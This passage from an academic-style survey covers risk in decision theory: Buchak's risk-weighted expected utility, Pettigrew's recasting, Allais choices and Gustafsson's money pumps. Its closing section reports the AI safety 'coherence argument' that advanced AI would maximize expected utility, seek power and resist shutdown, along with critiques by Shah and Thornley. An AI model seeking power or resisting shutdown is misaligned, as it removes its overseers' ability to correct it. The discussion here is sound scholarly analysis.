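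He argues against Broome with the example of someone who irrationally prefers one outcome to another, chooses it whenever she can, and would pay to get it. If Broome's principle requires us to give the two outcomes the same utility, we have to say that she violates the rule when she pays, even though her choice fits her desires. Schwarz would say that her choice follows the rule and her desire is irrational. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal, because economists want a "utility" of material goods that they can use to predict consumer behavior, and they do need narrow outcomes for that.

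Weirich's and Schwarz's replies complement each other. Every pattern of choice suits some possible set of aims, but a person who doesn't have those aims may choose badly by following it. As Tversky argued, behavior alone cannot refute a theory that allows unlimited redescription. But he was wrong to think such a theory can't guide anyone, since a person who knows what they want can still work out which option serves it best. The theory can no longer settle the argument between Savage and Allais, however, because both sets of choices can maximize expected utility.

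### Buchak's rule

Buchak puts risk into the rule instead of the outcomes. She thinks a cautious person may want exactly the same things as a bold one but prefer a different strategy for getting them, such as securing something good before trying for something better. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives a formula for risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. List an option's outcomes from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Then

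REU = u(x₁) + R(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + R(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight is R(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

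With R(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums, the Allais gambles come out as follows:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

The agent chooses A and D. This agent never turns down a free lottery ticket, unlike the one who deducts standard deviations, because any chance of an improvement adds value. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, lets R take infinite values. An agent can then give absolute priority to the worst or best outcome and still prefer any gamble that improves some chance of doing well without worsening another.

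In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) doubt that Buchak's rule can handle the Allais paradox once we describe outcomes in full. A life with $1 million is uncertain, so even A is a gamble. They find that, on one natural way of setting out the choices, the version of the rule in Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* is risk-seeking.

Measuring risk by standard deviation has a similar problem. Suppose that in the earlier example, where $5 million had utility 1.2, every option also carries uncertainty from the rest of life, independent of the lottery, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Moving from A to B then raises the total standard deviation by 0.032, and moving from C to D raises it by 0.040. The Allais choices would require the first increase to be larger, so no weight on risk can produce them.

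### Pettigrew's recasting and Buchak's reply

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that ordinary expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's rule allows. He attaches utilities to outcomes together with the acts that produce them. To find the new utility, he multiplies the old one by the outcome's weight under Buchak's rule and divides by its probability. For option B, the calculation is:

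| Outcome of B | Old utility | Buchak's weight | Probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.9701 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| $5 million | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The expected value of the new utilities is 0.9901, the same as B's risk-weighted expected utility. R and the old utilities fix all the new ones, so this construction, unlike the earlier one, is not empty. Buchak had argued that any such redescription would either leave too much open or assign conflicting utilities, since outcomes of equal utility can be listed in either order. Pettigrew treats outcomes of equal utility as a group, and Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

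Buchak also objected that utilities should belong to ends, while an outcome combined with an act mixes ends and means. Pettigrew replies in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that people already care how outcomes come about. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, he points out that someone may reasonably think a death is worse if they cause it than if someone else does.

Buchak's main reply is that the new utilities don't measure anything recognizable. In the table, winning $5 million has a much lower new utility than winning $1 million. Adding 1 to all the old utilities should make no difference, because the scale has no natural zero. But the new utilities then become 1.99 for nothing, 2.18 for $1 million and 0.30 for $5 million, which makes winning $5 million worse than winning nothing. Buchak shows the same effect with her own example and calls the new utility a "muddle" of two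 different attitudes. This is a strong objection if, like Weirich, we want utility to measure how much the agent wants an outcome.

Weirich's method can avoid the muddle by deducting the same amount from every outcome of an option. We could set that amount at the difference between the option's ordinary and risk-weighted expected utility, though neither Weirich nor Buchak proposes this. The deductions are then 0 for A, 0.0999 for B, 0.0979 for C and 0.1800 for D. With these deductions, each option's expected utility equals its score under Buchak's rule. The best outcome of B is still $5 million, and adding 1 to the old utilities doesn't change the deductions.

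Buchak could still object that caution is part of how a person pursues money, not something else they want. *Risk* describes the difference between the approaches as partly one of bookkeeping, but points out that people care about more than money and risk. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, because the toss is fair. Weirich can add fairness to the outcome, as he does with risk. Buchak's function R doesn't account for fairness, so if her outcomes record only who gets the treat, she would need to change the rule again.

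## What happens to arguments from axioms and money pumps

Two kinds of argument usually support expected utility theory. Representation theorems derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Money-pump arguments defend the axioms by describing situations in which anyone who breaks them will pay for something they could have had for free. Both require that we can move an outcome from one gamble to another without changing it. We can't do this with Weirich's outcomes, because each one includes the risk of the option that led to it.

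### Prizes that fit only one gamble

*What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2017) describes how von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to measure utility. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. We give X a utility of 1 and Z a utility of 0, then look for a lottery between X and Z that the agent finds exactly as good as Y. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of X, Y has a utility of 3/4. This works only if X is the same thing whether the agent wins it in a lottery or gets it for certain.

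Now let X be "$1 million, received without risk" and Z be "nothing, received without risk". A lottery between them is a risk, so nobody who enters it can receive either prize. *Risk* makes this point about the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. If "Abbie gets the treat" means she gets it without a coin toss, it can't be a prize in a coin toss. The axioms require the agent to rank all such lotteries, but it is hard to see how anyone could rank impossible ones.

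Savage's theorem has the same problem. It requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including one that gives "$1 million after running B's risk" on all hundred tickets, even though an option with the same outcome on every ticket carries no risk.

We could use lotteries over plain sums of money instead, but then the measurements are wrong for anyone who dislikes risk. Take the agent from the earlier examples, who gives the three sums utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 and deducts 0.1 times the standard deviation. This agent finds $1 million for certain as good as an 86.7% chance of $5 million. The lottery method therefore gives $5 million a utility of 1/0.867, or about 1.15, instead of 1.2, because it treats some of the agent's dislike of risk as part of the value of money. B then has an expected utility of 1.005 and A has 1, so we would predict that the agent chooses B,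 when the agent actually chooses A.

### Two ways to manage without the lotteries

Weirich avoids the problem by defining utilities independently of preferences. He then can't use a representation theorem to justify the expected-utility rule, so he needs another argument for it. *Risk* gives one based on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's principle that the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of the desirabilities of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing an option with two possible outcomes amounts to making it true that one or the other happens, so the option's desirability is its expected utility. This argument works just as well when the outcomes include risk, though anyone who prefers Buchak's rule will probably reject the averaging principle.

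The other solution is to keep deriving utilities from preferences but to replace lotteries with propositions, as Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did in the 1960s. For propositions X and Y that can't both be true, with probabilities P and desirabilities V, Jeffrey's principle is

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose "$1 million without risk" has desirability 1 and probability 0.3, and "nothing without risk" has desirability 0 and probability 0.1. The proposition that one or the other is true then has desirability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Unlike the lottery, this proposition is possible, because it is true if the agent takes either safe option.

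Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that Bolker's theorem makes the strong assumption that every proposition divides into more specific ones, without end. This excludes complete possible worlds, which are what Weirich means by outcomes, although propositions can describe those worlds in as much detail as we like. The theorem also proves less than Savage's, because different combinations of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences unless desirability has no upper or lower limit. James Joyce solves this by adding the agent's judgments about which propositions are more probable. Preferences are then no longer the only starting point, but that would hardly trouble Weirich, who doesn't start from preferences alone.

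### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances to Jeffrey's theory, such as "the chance of winning $100 is one half". An agent can then like or dislike a chance in its own right. Someone who values $100 twice as much as $50 may still prefer a certain $50 to a one-half chance of $100.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rules this out. It makes a lottery's value the weighted average of its prizes' values. As *What is Risk Aversion?* explains, this means that once an outcome has happened, the agent doesn't care what chance it had. Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires this indifference, because it is a view about what to value, not a matter of consistency. In their theory, a lottery's value is still a weighted average, but over outcomes such as "$0, when the chance of it was 1%". Their theory, which is based on preferences, is close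 to Weirich's approach. The main difference is that Weirich's risk depends on what the agent knows, so a bet on the coin under the cup is still risky even though the objective chance of heads is already either 0 or 1.

Their theory also covers preferences like Ellsberg's. One coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but the agent doesn't know which. Most people would rather win $10 if the fair coin lands heads than if the trick coin does. The fair coin gives a half chance of $10, while the trick coin gives either certainty or no chance. If certainty is worth 1, no chance 0 and a half chance 0.6, the fair coin is worth 0.6 and the trick coin 0.5.

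But this explanation restricts how the agent values money. If the agent also prefers a certain $5 to a half chance of $10, then $5 must be worth more than 0.6, so the second $5 is worth less than the first. Someone who values each $5 equally but dislikes risk would value the half chance at less than 0.5, and should therefore prefer the trick coin. The theory can't explain both kinds of caution by attitudes to chance alone.

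### The Allais choices in two stages

A different kind of argument against the Allais preferences splits the draw into two stages. The agent first learns whether the winning ticket is one of numbers 1 to 11, which has a probability of 0.11. If it is, the agent chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it isn't, the agent has no choice to make and receives $1 million in one version of the case and nothing in the other. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, the possible plans are the four Allais gambles:

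| If the ticket is 12–100 | Plan to take the million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | A | B |
| $0 | C | D |

An agent with the Allais preferences plans to take the million in the first version and to gamble in the second. But by the time the agent chooses, tickets 12 to 100 have been ruled out, and both versions offer the same two options. If only what is still possible matters, the agent should choose the same way in both, and so will depart from one of the plans.

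The agent in our example would gamble both times. The gamble has an average utility of 1.091 and a standard deviation of 0.345, so it scores 1.056, while the million scores 1. In the first version, this agent plans A and ends up with B.

### Turning the conflict into a money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) shows how such an agent could lose money. Suppose the agent already has A. Before the draw, someone offers to replace it with A minus a small fee worth 0.001 in utility. If the agent declines and the ticket drawn is numbered 1 to 11, the same person will offer to swap the million for the gamble.

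The agent knows all this in advance and can predict that they will accept the swap. Declining the first offer therefore amounts to choosing B, which scores 0.998, while paying the fee scores 0.999. So the agent pays the fee and, whichever ticket comes up, ends up with less than if they had declined both offers.

This pump works only on an agent who prefers the gamble when the choice arrives. A similar pump, starting from D, works on an agent who prefers the million. Neither works on someone who is indifferent between the gamble and the million, so Gustafsson gives another pump that works on anyone with the Allais preferences.

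A fair coin decides whether the agent gets C or B. After the toss, the agent can pay $2 to exchange C for D, or B for A, and will do so in either case. But a coin toss between C and B offers the same chances as one between D and A: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, the agent can therefore see that the exchanges will cost $2 without improving the chances, and so accepts an offer to cancel them for $1. The agent ends up with the original gamble minus $1, and could have kept that $1 by declining every offer.

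Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, had used a simpler version, adapted from Raiffa, without the offer to cancel. In that version, the agent pays for the exchanges and ends up with the same chances but less money. On some tickets the exchange brings a bigger prize, so the loss becomes certain only when the offer to cancel is added.

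The argument assumes that the agent will pay at least a little for something better, can predict their own choices, and prefers more money when the chances are the same. Even Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger version of this last assumption. The disputed assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a choice should depend only on what is still possible.

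### When earlier risks count

If outcomes include the risks the agent has run since the start, the two versions no longer offer the same options. Taking the million in one version means never having run a risk, while in the other the agent has already faced an 89% chance of nothing. The agent can then choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent.

This can defeat the coin-toss pump. Suppose our agent measures risk from before the toss, again using standard deviation. After tails, B scores higher than A (0.958 against 0.949) because the toss has already made the whole arrangement risky and choosing A would reduce that risk only slightly. The agent therefore keeps B. After heads, the agent still exchanges C for D, but that exchange is an improvement, so the agent has no reason to pay to cancel the offers.

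The earlier pump still works on this agent, however. When the agent gets to choose between the million and the gamble, the deduction for B's risk is only 0.012, so the gamble is worth 1.079 and the million is worth 1. Before the draw, the deduction made A better because B's average advantage was only 0.01. Now that 89 tickets have been ruled out, the gamble's average advantage is 0.091.

In the notation used earlier, the agent prefers A to B if r(B) − r(A) > d, but will keep to the plan only if

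r(B) − r(A) > d/0.11.

The dislike of B's extra risk must therefore be about nine times as strong. No weight on standard deviation achieves this, because the weight would have to be above 0.77, and any weight above 0.212 makes the agent prefer C to D. But an agent who deducts 0.1 for having taken any risk at all would prefer A to B and D to C, and would carry out both plans. So including risk in the outcomes protects only those people with the Allais preferences who care a great deal about never having taken a risk.

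Gustafsson would object that some of these concerns are irrational. He treats two outcomes as the same if a rational person must be indifferent between them, and argues that nobody should care, for its own sake, about sticking to an old plan or having been money-pumped. By the later choice, what the agent could have had is a sunk cost. Mongin and Baccelli similarly say of disappointment that "bygones are bygones", and point out that someone who loses the final gamble has missed the same $5 million in both versions.

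These objections are stronger against regret and loyalty to plans than against a dislike of risk. Gustafsson himself accepts that the mother can care whether a coin toss decided who got the treat, even though the toss is over when she hands it out. If the fairness of a past process can matter, we need a further reason why its riskiness can't. One possible reason is that unfairness wrongs a child, while a risk that passed without harm leaves nobody worse off. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about what is worth caring about and doesn't follow from consistency alone.

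Calling the agent's payment a loss requires assumptions about what the agent wants. A minus a fee is worse than A only if the fee is the only difference that matters to the agent. If the agent also values being spared a tempting choice later, they have bought something with the fee. Calling the payment a loss also assumes that the agent could have had A for free, although they would have taken the gamble when the time came. Gustafsson replies that only the agent's own preferences prevented them from getting A for free. This reply is reasonable because his argument criticizes those preferences.

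### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

AI safety researchers have a similar dispute, though it does not derive from Weirich's work. According to a "coherence argument", an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Advanced AI would avoid such strategies, the argument goes, so it would maximize expected utility. Many people infer that it would also seek power and resist being shut down. Rohin Shah replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories of the universe. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise treats expected-utility maximization as compatible with any ranking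 of final outcomes.

One answer is to assume that the AI cares only about how the world ends up, so that paying to go round in a circle is a real loss. Shah agrees that the theorems imply more in that case but sees no reason to assume that an AI will have such preferences. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect utility maximizers, but adds that competition may favor such agents and that reinforcement learning trains AI with an explicit numerical reward. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing AI models on choices between fixed options, such as ways to spend a budget, where the axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. It cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly obeyed the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

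The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different criticism in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The representation theorems aren't about bad strategies, and money-pump arguments reach conclusions about them only with extra assumptions. For example, an agent may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to one of them. Such an agent can avoid being money-pumped through these gaps in its preferences by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, and this never requires it to act against its preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's defenses of the other axioms assume there are no such gaps. That is true of the defense of the version of independence that the representation theorem needs, but Gustafsson's pump against the Allais preferences doesn't rely on that assumption. Thornley's policy wouldn't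 help our Allais agent, because keeping to plan A would mean refusing a gamble that the agent, by then, strictly prefers.
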